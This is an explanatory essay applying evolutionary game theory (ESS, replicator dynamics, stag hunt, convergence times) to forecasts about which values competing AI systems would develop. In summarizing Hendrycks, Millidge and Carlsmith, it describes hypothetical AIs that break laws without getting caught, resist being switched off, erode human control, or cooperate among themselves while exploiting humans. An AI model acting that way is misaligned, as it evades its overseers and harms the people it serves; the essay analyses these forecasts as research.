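# Evolutionary stability and fast, non-equilibrium AI competition

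## Evolutionarily stable strategies and what they assume

A way of behaving is an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) if, once nearly everyone in a population uses it, no rare alternative can displace it by selection. The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price popularized the term in a 1973 paper that tried to explain why animals of the same species so seldom use their most dangerous weapons when they fight each other. Social scientists and philosophers have since applied the idea to customs and beliefs, which people copy from one another. Some writers on artificial intelligence now use it, or a looser notion of long-run selection, to predict which values will survive competition among AI systems, and they reach opposite conclusions.

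Selection among animals usually acts on large populations over many generations. Competition in AI has lasted only years, and a small number of developers build the most capable models. Engineers redesign those models between releases, and the competition may end before it reaches a stable pattern, for instance because one firm pulls far ahead or governments intervene. These differences raise the question of whether predictions based on evolutionary stability still hold for AI.

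### Games, payoffs and fitness

In game theory, a game consists of players, the strategies open to them, and a numerical payoff for each player under every combination of strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Miękisz (2018), in *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics*, gives the prisoner's dilemma as an example. Two suspects can each stay silent or testify against the other. If both stay silent, each gets three years off his sentence; if both testify, each gets one year off. If only one testifies, he gets five years off and the other gets none. Each suspect gets more years off by testifying, whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to testify, although both would do better by staying silent.

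Evolutionary game theory drops the classical assumption that players reason about their payoffs. Each member of a population has a strategy, and its payoff is its fitness, the rate at which its type gains or keeps copies relative to other types. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, saw this use of fitness as the main justification for applying game theory to animals. A theorist of human conflict has to put money, injury and death on one scale of value, whereas for animals reproductive success is that scale.

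AI models have no such scale. A type of model may spread because customers pay for it, because its developer builds the next model on it, or because rivals imitate it, and a model can do well in one of these ways and badly in another. Anyone who applies the theory to AI has to say which kind of copying the payoffs measure.

### The two conditions for an ESS

Write E(I, J) for the payoff to a player of strategy I who meets a player of strategy J. Strategy I is an ESS if, for every other strategy J, one of the following holds:

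1. E(I, I) > E(J, I)
2. E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J)

Under the first condition, a newcomer does worse against residents than residents do against each other. Under the second, the newcomer does just as well against residents as residents do against each other, but residents do better against newcomers than newcomers do against each other. Maynard Smith set out roughly this test in 1974, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Evolutionary Game Theory* treat the 1973 definition as logically equivalent to his later, standard one.

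The order of the two conditions follows from the newcomers' rarity. If a small share ε of the population plays J, the average payoffs are:

Residents: (1 − ε)E(I, I) + εE(I, J)

Newcomers: (1 − ε)E(J, I) + εE(J, J)

When ε is tiny, nearly every meeting is with a resident, so the comparison depends on the first terms. The rare meetings with newcomers matter only when those terms are equal.

Every ESS is a Nash equilibrium when all players use it, but some Nash equilibria are not evolutionarily stable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives a simple example. Two players who both choose A get 2 each, and every other pairing gives each player 1. Everyone playing B is a Nash equilibrium, since a player who switches to A alone still gets 1. But A players never earn less than B players, and as soon as two of them meet, they earn 2 each and A begins to spread.

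### The hawk–dove game

Two animals contest a prize worth V. A hawk attacks and goes on until it is injured or its opponent backs down, and an injury costs C. A dove retreats if the other attacks. Two hawks are equally likely to win, so each averages (V − C)/2. A hawk that meets a dove takes V and leaves the dove with nothing, and two doves share the prize at V/2 each. With V = 2 and C = 4, the payoffs to the animal named on the left are:

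| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

Hawks can invade a population of doves, because a lone hawk gets 2 while the doves get 1. Doves can also invade a population of hawks, because a dove that retreats gets 0 while the hawks average −1. Let x be the share of hawks. A hawk then averages 2 − 3x and a dove 1 − x. With 10% hawks, hawks average 1.7 and doves 0.9, so hawks spread. With 90% hawks, the averages are −0.7 and 0.1, so doves spread. The two averages are equal at x = 0.5. In general, the stable share of hawks is V/C when the value of the prize, V, is less than the loss from injury, C. If V is larger than C, hawks do better in any mix and take over.

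A strategy I that plays hawk half the time passes the ESS test through the second condition, because every strategy ties against it with a payoff of 0.5. If a newcomer J plays hawk with some other probability p, the resident's advantage in meetings with the newcomer, E(I, J) − E(J, J), is 2(p − 0.5)², which is positive for every p except 0.5. The same stable state can consist of individuals that each mix the two behaviours, or of pure hawks and pure doves in equal numbers. It is not the best state for the population in either case, because everyone averages 0.5, while a population of doves would average 1.

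The result depends on contestants being interchangeable. Miękisz notes that the game has two other Nash equilibria, in which one player is always the hawk and the other always the dove. A population can use these only if contestants can tell which role each of them has. Maynard Smith showed, for contests that the more persistent animal wins, that a rule such as "the later arrival retreats" can be stable even when arriving first gives no advantage in the contest. In *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) give the general result that, when two populations play separate roles, a rest point attracts nearby states only if it is a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that any player who deviates alone does worse. The half-and-half mixture is not strict, so it is no longer stable. This matters for AI because an established leader and a new entrant are rarely interchangeable.

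### The replicator equation

The ESS conditions compare payoffs at one state of the population. To describe how the population moves, Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, supposed that each type grows at a rate equal to its fitness. If type i has fitness fᵢ and the average fitness is F, the whole population grows at rate F, and the share xᵢ of type i changes according to

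dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − F)

A type gains share while its fitness is above average and loses share while it is below. This is the replicator equation, and the behaviour that it describes goes by the name of replicator dynamics. For hawks and doves with the payoffs above, it becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2x)

The right-hand side is positive when fewer than half the animals are hawks and negative when more than half are, so the share of hawks moves towards 0.5 in any population that contains both types. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the same equation results without reproduction if each player looks at one other player chosen at random and adopts that player's strategy with a probability proportional to how much better it did. Developers that imitate successful rivals could therefore, in principle, produce the same dynamics.

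Taylor and Jonker proved that, under a mild technical condition, a population that starts close to an ESS moves towards it. Hofbauer, Schuster and Sigmund (1979), in *A Note on Evolutionary Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, showed that the condition is unnecessary. The converse is false, because a population can also settle at a point that is not an ESS.

Taylor and Jonker's counterexample has three strategies, with payoff rows (2, 1, 5), (5, 1, 0) and (1, 4, 3). All three earn the same when their shares are 15/35, 11/35 and 9/35. A small group of newcomers containing only types 1 and 2, in the ratio 18 to 17, does better on average than the residents, so the state is not an ESS. Inside the group, though, type 2 earns far more than type 1 and outgrows it. The group then loses the composition that gave it the advantage, and the population spirals back to where it was. The group could keep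 its advantage only if type 2 passed some of its gains to type 1. Animals of different types seldom have a way to do this, but an AI company can use the income from one product to keep another going, so the stricter ESS test may sometimes suit companies better than the plain dynamics.

With only two strategies, the two notions of stability coincide. With three or more, there may be no ESS. Rock-paper-scissors has none, and under the replicator equation the shares of the three types circle around one-third each without settling. Hofbauer and Sigmund show that if a loss lowers a player's payoff by more than a win raises it, the cycles grow wider until each type in turn makes up nearly the whole population. Equilibrium analysis of that game would predict shares of one-third each, which the population never approaches.

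### Stability and speed

The ESS conditions are inequalities between payoffs and do not involve time. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number does not change whether they hold. Dividing the prize and the injury cost in the hawk–dove game by 100, to 0.02 and 0.04, leaves the stable share of hawks at one half. But it also makes the right-hand side of the replicator equation a hundred times smaller, so the population takes a hundred times as long to make the same change in shares. The ESS conditions test whether a common behaviour can resist rare alternatives. Calculating how long a population takes to reach an ESS requires the actual differences in fitness and the starting shares.

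The ESS conditions also don't determine which stable state a population will reach. In Miękisz's version of the stag hunt, two hunters who cooperate on a stag get 5 each, a hunter who goes after a hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who waits for the stag alone gets 0. Hunting stag and hunting hare are both ESSs. Under the replicator equation, everyone ends up hunting stag if more than 60% of the population does so at the start, and everyone ends up hunting hare if fewer than 60% do. Each of these ranges is a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which a population moves to a given equilibrium. The philosophers Huttegger and Zollman concluded from their work on signalling games that evolution may be unable to reach some ESSs.

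### The assumptions

In *The basic model*, a chapter of his book on evolution and games, Maynard Smith (1982) admitted that in 1973 he had been unaware of many of the assumptions he was making. Six of them matter for AI: a large population, faithful inheritance, small and rare variation, fixed payoffs, many rounds of selection and no end point.

The replicator equation treats each strategy's share of the population as a quantity that changes smoothly. Hofbauer and Sigmund note that this requires either that the population be infinitely large or that the shares be read as averages over many populations. In a small population, luck can outweigh a difference in fitness, and theorists have defined separate versions of the ESS for finite populations. Only a few developers compete at the frontier of AI. Counting running copies of models instead would give a much larger population, but all copies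 of one model change together when its developer updates it, so they are not independent members.

The standard model also assumes that members of a population meet at random. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes work by Nowak and May in which players on a grid play the prisoner's dilemma only with their neighbours. Defection takes over with one set of payoffs, as the replicator equation predicts, but with another, cooperators and defectors coexist in a repeating cycle, even though defection is still the better choice in any single meeting. AI systems that deal mainly with others on the same platform would be more like the players on the grid than like a population that meets at random.

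Taylor and Jonker assume that offspring use their parent's strategy. Selection can build up a trait only if the trait survives copying. For AI, this would mean that a new model keeps the dispositions (stable tendencies in behaviour) that made its predecessor successful, even when the developer has changed the training data or the instructions for its behaviour. Imitation between companies may also fail to preserve the successful trait, because a company can see that a rival's product sells without knowing which feature is responsible.

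An ESS is safe only against alternatives that start out rare. The share below which a newcomer fails is called the invasion barrier. In the stag hunt it is 40%, so hare hunters entering a population of stag hunters die out if they start below that share and take over if they start above it. In biology a mutation normally begins with one individual, but a large AI developer can change the behaviour of every copy of its model in a single update. If it holds half the market, the new behaviour starts at a 50% share. The replicator equation also cannot introduce a strategy that nobody uses, so a population of only cooperators would stay that way forever in the model, whereas engineers can invent a strategy that has never existed.

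These models assume a fixed payoff table, so fitness depends only on the current mix of types. Suppose that V, the value of a market to AI developers, is 2, and C, the cost of a damaging fight over it, is 4. A new liability law that doubles C to 8 reduces the stable share of hawks from one half to one quarter. If the market then grows to be worth more than 8, hawks take over entirely. Prices, regulations and customers' tastes can all change the payoffs while selection is still under way. Even when the payoffs are fixed, delayed information can keep the population from settling. Miękisz reports that in games of the hawk–dove kind, players who imitate others based on earlier payoffs still reach the mixed equilibrium if the delay is short. If the delay is long enough, the equilibrium becomes unstable and the population oscillates around it.

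In a round of selection, some variants survive or multiply and others drop out. The replicator equation assumes very many rounds, each with a small effect. Taylor and Jonker found that an ESS can lose its stability when change comes in separate generations, because a single step can carry the population past the equilibrium. AI models arrive in separate releases, and if each release counts as a round, there have been few rounds. Customers choose between models far more often. Those choices decide which existing model people use, but they affect the next model only if its developer responds to them.

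The theory sets no end date for competition. Hofbauer and Sigmund define an attracting state as one that the population approaches as time goes to infinity, and under the replicator equation no type present at the start disappears in finite time. Competition in AI could stop on a particular day, through a merger, an agreed halt or one developer's lasting dominance. The relevant outcome would then be the mix of types on that day. A population that began with 10% hawks and stopped early would still be mostly doves, even though its ESS is half hawks. Developers who expect an end may also act differently beforehand, for instance by accepting losses now to be ahead when it comes. The replicator equation leaves this out, since a type's growth depends only on current payoffs.

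## What equilibrium analysis predicts about the values of AI systems

Forecasts of where long-run competition would take the values of AI systems range from ruthless selfishness to something close to human kindness. They are based on informal reasoning about which kinds of system would last. Economists who study the evolution of preferences have worked out more exact conditions under which selfish or moral motives are stable, and their results help explain why the forecasts disagree.

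### Selection for selfishness

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. He reasons that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, that it tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that the conditions under which it produces altruism will not hold between AIs and humans.

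For the first premise, Hendrycks relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. He argues that AI agents will vary because users want them for different tasks. They will resemble their predecessors, even when a developer trains a new model from scratch, because developers reuse the architectures, data and training environments that worked before. The more useful agents will spread faster. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich object that selection by people who plan ahead need not favour selfish traits. Hendrycks expects people to lose much of that control, because companies that hand more decisions to AI and check those decisions less will outcompete those that hold back. He allows that unprecedented global coordination could prevent this.

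To support the second premise, Hendrycks imagines one company that tells its agent never to break the law and another that tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when that would help, so he expects agents like it to do better overall. Similarly, an AI that is hard to switch off will tend to outlast one that is easy to, whether or not anyone intended this. The first argument assumes that having the extra option doesn't change how others treat the agent, but a customer who can tell the two agents apart may refuse to deal with the less scrupulous one.

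Hendrycks considers whether the mechanisms that usually explain cooperation among animals would protect humans. Reciprocity works while each side has something to offer, so it would fail once AIs gained little from working with people. Kin selection favours helping a relative when the benefit, multiplied by the degree of relatedness, exceeds the cost. AIs resemble each other more than they resemble humans, so kin selection would lead them to favour each other. Competition between groups rewards cooperation within a group and hostility towards outsiders, and all-AI groups might do better than groups that include humans.

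Hendrycks also appeals to evolutionary stability, noting that a population of altruists cannot last because selfish individuals exploit it. But this does not show that selfishness takes over. In the hawk–dove game, if the prize is worth 2 and an injury subtracts 4, invading hawks stop spreading once they make up half the population.

### Selection for cooperation

Beren Millidge, another AI researcher, gave a more hopeful forecast in December 2025 for a world in which many AIs of similar power compete. Competition favours cooperation because groups that cooperate beat individuals who fight alone. But a group falls apart unless it can deter members who take the benefits without contributing. Millidge thinks that human values developed largely as solutions to this problem. Affection holds alliances together, anger leads people to punish cheats, and ideas such as duty and justice allow a society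 to teach its rules to each generation. Other social animals seem to share some of these drives. He argues that if competition produced such values in humans, it could produce similar ones among AIs.

He expects this only under certain conditions:

- The AIs have roughly equal power, so that a coalition can restrain any one of them.
- Both sides can gain from dealing with each other.
- Agents can deter cheating and deception.
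- They remember past dealings and have reputations to protect.
- They can communicate well enough to negotiate.
- They cannot work out the best action in every case, so they rely on general rules such as "do not steal".

The last condition concerns values more than cooperation. An AI with enough computing power could calculate each time whether cheating would benefit it. It might still cooperate every time, but it wouldn't need a rule against theft. Perfect monitoring would have a similar effect, since agents that cannot deceive each other have little need for honesty as a value.

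A repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how much reputation and memory can matter. In each round, two cooperators get 5 each and two defectors get 3 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 7 and the cooperator gets 2. Suppose everyone plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's last move. If there is always an 80% chance of another round, a pair plays five rounds on average, and each player expects 25. A newcomer who always defects expects 7 from the first round and 12 from the rest, for a total of 19, so defection doesn't spread. If the chance of another round is only 20%, the tit-for-tat players expect 6.25 and the defector 7.75, so defection spreads.

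However, a population of defectors is also stable, even when the chance of another round is 80%. Defectors score an average of 15 points against each other, while a lone tit-for-tat player among them averages 14, because it loses a point in the first round and never recovers it. Millidge's conditions therefore make cooperation possible but do not guarantee it.

The conditions also don't determine how AIs would treat humans. If humans have little power and little to offer, AIs could meet every condition among themselves and still exclude humans. Millidge suggests connecting human brains to computers so that people can take part in the AIs' society. Like Millidge, Hendrycks thinks AIs may well cooperate with each other. Their forecasts differ mainly on whether the resulting values would extend to humans.

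### Values that aim only at growth

In a 2025 talk called "Can goodness compete?", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether good values would survive even if people could make AI systems pursue exactly the values they chose. He set aside the next hundred years to focus on the very long term. He assumes that machines will eventually outcompete humans at almost all work, but machines could still compete on behalf of human values.

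One reason for optimism is the strategy-stealing assumption, a term from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. An AI that cares about welfare and an AI that wants only to make paperclips both need resources to pursue their goals. If the welfare-minded AI can copy any strategy that works for its rival and use the resources it gains to promote welfare, its values put it at no disadvantage.

Carlsmith's main counterexample is a system with "locust-like" values that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. It might burn most of a new galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. Even the paperclip maker would refuse to do this, because it wants the galaxy's resources for paperclips, so it could lose the race. Both sides in an ordinary arms race would rather spend less and could agree to do so, but a locust-like rival has no reason to agree because it values the consumption itself.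 Carlsmith also mentions more familiar handicaps, such as a refusal to lie, a duty to protect fragile humans, and time spent reflecting before acting.

He concludes that the strategy-stealing assumption may well be false and that the best futures would probably require limits on competition, although he worries about the control needed to enforce them. He chose locusts from all possible value systems because they would have an advantage, and he acknowledges that this weakens his example. The danger depends on whether any actual process would create them. He also doubts that value systems can be ranked in a single order of competitiveness. If they beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, there may be no winner for the population to settle on.

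### Which preferences are stable

Hendrycks, Millidge and Carlsmith make claims about values, but the ESS conditions in their original form apply to strategies. In 1992, the economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari pioneered the indirect evolutionary approach, which connects the two. Each player acts on its preferences, but how fast its type spreads depends only on the resulting payoffs. For example, a player may care about fairness or revenge, and its type will spread if acting on those concerns raises its payoff.

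Later work found that selfish preferences prevail when players meet at random and cannot observe each other's preferences. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, kept preferences private but dropped the assumption of random meetings. Let π(x, y) be the payoff to a player who uses strategy x against strategy y. Players of the type they call *homo moralis* maximize

u(x, y) = (1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x)

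The first term contains the player's own payoff, and the second contains the payoff the player would get if the other player acted the same way. The weight κ, between 0 and 1, is the degree of morality. A player is purely selfish at κ = 0, and at κ = 1 follows a version of Kant's rule, doing what would be best if everyone did it.

Take a single round of the prisoner's dilemma above. With κ = 0.2, defecting against a cooperator is worth 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 3 = 6.2 to the player. The other values follow in the same way:

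| | κ = 0.2 | κ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate with a cooperator | 5 | 5 |
| Defect against a cooperator | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| Cooperate with a defector | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| Defect against a defector | 3 | 3 |

A player with κ = 0.2 prefers to defect whatever the other player does, and a player with κ = 0.8 prefers to cooperate. In this game, Alger and Weibull find that everyone defects when κ is 1/4 or less and everyone cooperates when it is 2/3 or more. Between those limits, the probability that a player cooperates rises with κ, and it is two thirds at κ = 0.5.

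The stable degree of morality, κ, depends on who meets whom. Alger and Weibull measure this with an index of assortativity, σ. When newcomers are very rare, σ is the probability that a newcomer meets another of its own type. It is 0 if everyone meets at random and 1/2 for siblings who inherit their values from a randomly chosen parent. Their main theorem is that the stable value of κ equals σ.

The reason is that a rare newcomer who plays y among residents who play x earns, on average,

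(1 − σ)π(y, x) + σπ(y, y)

This is the *homo moralis* formula with σ in place of κ, so the table also gives the average payoffs of rare newcomers. Residents with κ = σ already choose the strategy that maximizes this payoff, so a newcomer who behaves differently does worse if the residents have only one best choice. If σ is 0.2, a cooperator among defectors averages 2.6 while the defectors get 3, and the cooperator's type dies out. If σ is 0.8, the cooperator averages 4.4 and its type spreads.

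In an example from Alger and Weibull, a teacher changes the ethical views of 40 business students in a class of 100, and each graduate has a 50% chance of forming a partnership with a classmate. The index σ is then about 0.2, too low to support cooperation in this prisoner's dilemma. It could be higher for AI. If a small developer gave all its agents a new disposition and 80% of their dealings were with each other, σ would be about 0.8. If they dealt mainly with customers and rivals' agents, σ would be close to 0, and selfishness would be stable.

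The stable degree of morality can also vary by partner. In a model where new values arise within one group and players can recognise each other's group, Alger and Weibull find that players behave morally towards their own group and selfishly towards others. If AIs and humans were two such groups, the AIs could treat each other well and exploit humans. This would fit Hendrycks's forecast and much of Millidge's.

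In Alger and Weibull's model, players cannot choose whom they meet. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) lets them choose, and the types that prevail prefer partners of their own type and play efficiently with them. This remains true when preferences are private, because players can sort themselves by visible labels. AI agents that could choose their partners might sort themselves the same way, for instance by developer.

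### Who can observe whose preferences

If others can observe a player's preferences, they may treat that player differently. As Alger and Weibull note, a firm can earn more profit by rewarding its manager for sales as well as profits, if its competitors know about the contract. The competitors then expect the firm to produce more, so they produce less.

In the stag hunt, visible preferences can help players cooperate. Suppose everyone hunts hare and gets 3. Newcomers arrive who hunt stag with anyone they recognise as one of their own and hare with everyone else. They get 3 when they meet residents and 5 when they meet each other, so they spread. They spread even if they recognise each other in only one of every hundred meetings, because they never get less than the residents and occasionally get more. The economists Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya proved in 2007 that a small chance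 of seeing an opponent's preferences can make an otherwise stable equilibrium unstable.

Their result holds only if what a player sees is reliable. *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”* (Pardo, 2017) showed that if the signal is almost uninformative, all strict Nash equilibria remain stable, no matter how often players receive it. In the stag hunt, newcomers who acted on such a signal would usually hunt stag with a hare hunter and get nothing.

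In the hawk–dove game, by contrast, visible preferences can help aggressors. Suppose most players care only about their own payoffs, but a few are known to attack every time. A payoff-maximizer who meets an attacker retreats, because retreating yields 0 and fighting yields −1, and the attacker takes 2. Two payoff-maximizers who meet average only 0.5 each. With only these two types, attackers spread to 60% of the population, and the average payoff falls to 0.2. If nobody could recognise the attackers, they could not invade, because the payoff-maximizers' half-and-half mixture of hawk and dove is an ESS.

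Millidge suggests that AIs may be able to read each other's code or internal states, which would make their preferences far more visible than human preferences. That could support cooperation in games like the stag hunt and intimidation in games like hawk–dove. Equilibrium analysis can therefore validly predict either selfish or cooperative AI, depending on its assumptions about how AIs meet, what they can observe and which games they play.

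### Behaviour and values

Even a correct prediction of stable behaviour would not identify the values behind it. If σ is 0.2 in the prisoner's dilemma above, the stable degree of morality is 0.2, but players with that degree of morality always defect, just as purely selfish players do. Both types earn the same, so selection favours neither. Alger and Weibull call types that behave like the residents "behavioral alikes", and their theorem does not establish stability against them.

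They also describe a case in which selfishness and altruism lead to the same choice. Two players get nothing if they choose the same action. If they choose differently, the one who chose A gets 2 and the one who chose B gets 1. A visitor arrives in a country where everyone chooses A. A selfish visitor picks B, because 1 is better than nothing. An altruist who wants the largest total payoff also picks B. A visitor who follows Kant's rule picks each action half the time, because that would be best if everyone did it. The locals would rather meet the selfish visitor than the Kantian one, because they get 2 when the visitor picks B and nothing when the visitor picks A.

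Hendrycks defines selfishness by behaviour, so an AI that takes over a person's job may count as selfish without any selfish intent. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) also counts an AI as selfish if it helps people to build more intelligent AIs that are harder to understand, because this reduces human control. An AI that sincerely wanted to help could do the same. But Hendrycks also writes that selfish AIs would have no motivation to cooperate with humans. This is a claim about motives, and a prediction about behaviour isn't enough to support it on its own.

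The same gap affects the other forecasts. An AI that wants paperclips but delays making them until it has finished expanding could act like a locust-like system for a very long time, as long as it was willing to expand as wastefully. If two models never deceive customers, one because it values honesty and the other because it expects customers to check, both may sell equally well. Competition would favour neither model until customers stopped checking.

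## How long selection takes to reach an equilibrium

Knowing which AI behaviour is stable helps predict the next decade only if selection can produce that behaviour within the decade. How long selection takes depends on the game. When one type has a constant advantage, a short formula gives the number of rounds. In games with several equilibria, selection can take longer than any realistic period of competition, and some populations never settle into an equilibrium.

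### A constant advantage

Suppose that type A grows faster than type B by a fixed amount s per round. If A's share of the population is x, the replicator equation becomes

dx/dt = sx(1 − x)

The simplest way to solve it is to follow the odds, x/(1 − x), which is the ratio of A to B. This ratio grows exponentially at rate s, so the time that A needs to go from a share x₀ to a share x₁ is

T = (1/s) ln[x₁(1 − x₀) / (x₀(1 − x₁))]

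Suppose s is 0.1 and A rises from 1% to 99% of the population. Its odds go from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801. The natural logarithm of 9,801 is 9.19, and dividing by 0.1 gives about 92 rounds. The first 24 rounds take A from 1% to 10%, the next 44 take it to 90%, and the last 24 take it to 99%. After ten rounds A still has less than 3% of the population, although it has had the better strategy from the start. The whole change would take 92 years if each round lasted a year, and under eight years if each lasted a month.

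The time selection takes is inversely proportional to the advantage s, so a rise from 1% to 99% takes 919 rounds when s is 0.01 and nine when s is 1. The starting share matters much less because it enters the formula through a logarithm. When s is 0.1, a type that starts at 1% reaches 99% in 92 rounds, and a type that starts 10,000 times rarer, at one in a million, takes 184. These figures treat growth as continuous. If A's odds instead rise by 10% once each round, the change from 1% to 99% takes 96 rounds rather than 92.

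An advantage that varies from round to round adds up in the same way. A type needs a total advantage of 4.6 to go from 1% to half the population and another 4.6 to reach 99%. If its advantage is 0.1 per round for 46 rounds and then -0.1 per round for the next 46, it returns to its starting share.

### Returning to a stable mixture

In the hawk–dove game the advantage changes with the mix of types. With the earlier payoffs, and with w as the amount by which one unit of payoff raises a type's growth rate per round, the share of hawks follows

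dx/dt = wx(1 − x)(1 − 2x)

Now write x = 0.5 + d, where d is a small deviation from the ESS. The factor x(1 − x) is close to 0.25 and the factor 1 − 2x equals −2d, so

dd/dt ≈ −0.5wd

The deviation therefore shrinks in proportion to e^(−wt/2), halving every 1.39/w rounds. That is 14 rounds with w = 0.1 and 139 with w = 0.01. For any prize V smaller than the injury cost C, the rate 0.5w becomes wV(C − V)/(2C).

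The return slows because selection weakens as the population approaches the mixture. At 60% hawks and w = 0.1, doves grow faster than hawks by 0.02 per round. At 51% hawks, the difference is 0.002. The share of hawks takes about 46 rounds to fall from 60% to 51%, and about another 46 to fall from 51% to 50.1%.

Selection can weaken faster still when types differ by degree, for instance in how often they cooperate. Cebra and Strang (2024), in *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors*, studied a case where traits follow a bell curve and no new variants appear. After a large number of rounds t, the population's variance shrinks only in proportion to 1/t, because selection has smaller differences to act on as members become more alike. If the first halving takes 50 rounds, the next takes 100 and the one after that 200.

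Having many strategies to choose from can also delay equilibrium. *Choice Paralysis in Evolutionary Games* (Anderson, 2025) constructs a game in which the population reaches equilibrium for any finite number of strategies but gets stuck at a non-equilibrium state when there are infinitely many. This can happen if players switch strategies more slowly as the number of strategies grows.

### Simulated times in three games

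Cebra and Strang also simulated three familiar games. Each competitor had its own probability of choosing the first of two actions. Cebra and Strang scored a competitor against an opponent by estimating how often a group playing like the competitor would take over from an equally large group playing like the opponent. In each epoch, competitors played a random selection of the others, and the more successful ones tended to reproduce. Their offspring, which differed from them by small random amounts, replaced the entire population.

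| Game | Both choose first action | First against second | Second against first | Both choose second action | Epochs to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | Fewer than 10 |
| Stag hunt | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 | About 100 |
| Chicken | 1,000 | 999 | 1,001 | 0 | Nearly 250 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting scores 1 point more whatever the other player does, so selection pushes the population towards defection until everyone defects. Chicken has the structure of the hawk–dove game. Two drivers head towards each other, and one who stays on course while the other swerves gains one extra point, but both lose everything if neither swerves. Staying on course and swerving score equally when 99.9% of drivers swerve. Near that point, a driver gains very little by changing behaviour, which probably helps explain why selection takes so long to reach it.

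Each epoch in these simulations replaced every competitor, so the figures reflect strong selection. They are more useful for comparing games than for forecasting. If competition among AI developers resembled a prisoner's dilemma, it could reach the predicted equilibrium about 25 times sooner than if it resembled chicken.

### Waiting for rare mistakes

Under the replicator equation, the outcome of a stag hunt depends on the starting point. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, removed this dependence by assuming that players never stop making mistakes. Peyton Young published a similar model the same year. Occasionally, so many players err at once that the population moves from one equilibrium to the other. If mistakes are rare, the population spends nearly all its time at the equilibrium that is harder to leave, which theorists call stochastically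 stable. In games with two players and two strategies, this is the risk-dominant equilibrium, whose strategy does better against an opponent equally likely to play either strategy.

In Miękisz's stag hunt, hare is risk-dominant, because it always pays 3, while stag pays 5 or 0 and averages 2.5 against an opponent who is equally likely to do either. Suppose that in every round each hunter chooses whatever would have paid best against the previous round's mix, but does the opposite 5% of the time. A population of stag hunters switches to hare once more than 40% of them err in the same round. The average wait is:

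| Number of hunters | Rounds before the population leaves stag |
|---|---|
| 5 | About 860 |
| 10 | About 16,000 |
| 20 | About 5 million |
| 50 | About 130 trillion |

To switch back from hare to stag, more than 60% of the hunters must err at the same time. With ten hunters, this would take about 12 million rounds, so in the long run they hunt hare about 99.9% of the time. But with 50 hunters, the long-run prediction would take longer than a human lifetime to come true.

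The prediction also depends on the hunters making mistakes equally often whether they hunt stag or hare. If the ten hunters made mistakes only 1% of the time while hunting stag, perhaps because they had more to lose, they would take about 41 million rounds to leave stag but still 12 million to leave hare, so stag would become the more common outcome. For AI, how often developers try something new under each standard of behaviour could matter as much as the payoffs.

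Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, drew attention to how long selection can take to reach an equilibrium. He concluded that when a large population mixes uniformly, history largely determines what people do over any finite period. The effects of an early accident could then last for any period of practical interest, even without switching costs.

### When mistakes depend on their cost

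The enormous waits come from assuming that mistakes are equally likely however much payoff they lose. Kreindler and Young (2013), in *Fast convergence in evolutionary equilibrium selection*, used a model in which mistakes that lose less payoff are more common, and found that even a fully mixed population can converge quickly.

In the stag hunt, let D be the average payoff of stag minus the payoff of hare, and suppose each hunter chooses hare with probability 1/(1 + e^(βD)), where a larger β means fewer mistakes. When everyone hunts stag, D is 2. With β = 1.3, about 7% then choose hare by mistake. This lowers the average payoff of stag in the next round, so mistakes lose less and become more frequent, which lowers it again. In a large population, the share of stag hunters falls below one half after 16 rounds and to about 3% after 20, and adding more hunters doesn't make this take longer.

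The threshold in this example is a mistake rate of about 6% when everyone is hunting stag. Above that rate, the population shifts to hunting hare without any unlikely coincidence. Below it, there is still a stable state in which most hunt stag, and a large population again leaves that state only when many chance errors happen at once. Near the threshold, a small difference in the mistake rate separates a change in 20 rounds from one in millions, so a forecaster who knew the payoffs exactly but the mistake rate only roughly could not tell which to expect.

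Fudenberg, Imhof and Ellison (2019), in *Fast convergence in evolutionary models*, define a model as having fast convergence to a set of states if the expected time to reach the set stays bounded as the number of players grows, while the expected time to leave it does not. The bound can be large, so a model that is fast in this sense can still need more rounds than a real competition has.

### Who interacts with whom

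Ellison found that the wait is also shorter when players interact only with their neighbours. Suppose the 50 stag hunters stand in a ring and each hunts only with the two beside it. A hunter with one stag hunter and one hare hunter as neighbours averages 2.5 from stag and 3 from hare, so it chooses hare. Two adjacent hunters who choose hare by mistake in the same round can therefore start a block of hare hunters that grows by two per round. With a 5% mistake rate, such a pair appears within about nine rounds on average, and its block could cover the ring in another 24. The same hunters would need 130 trillion rounds if each responded to the whole population.

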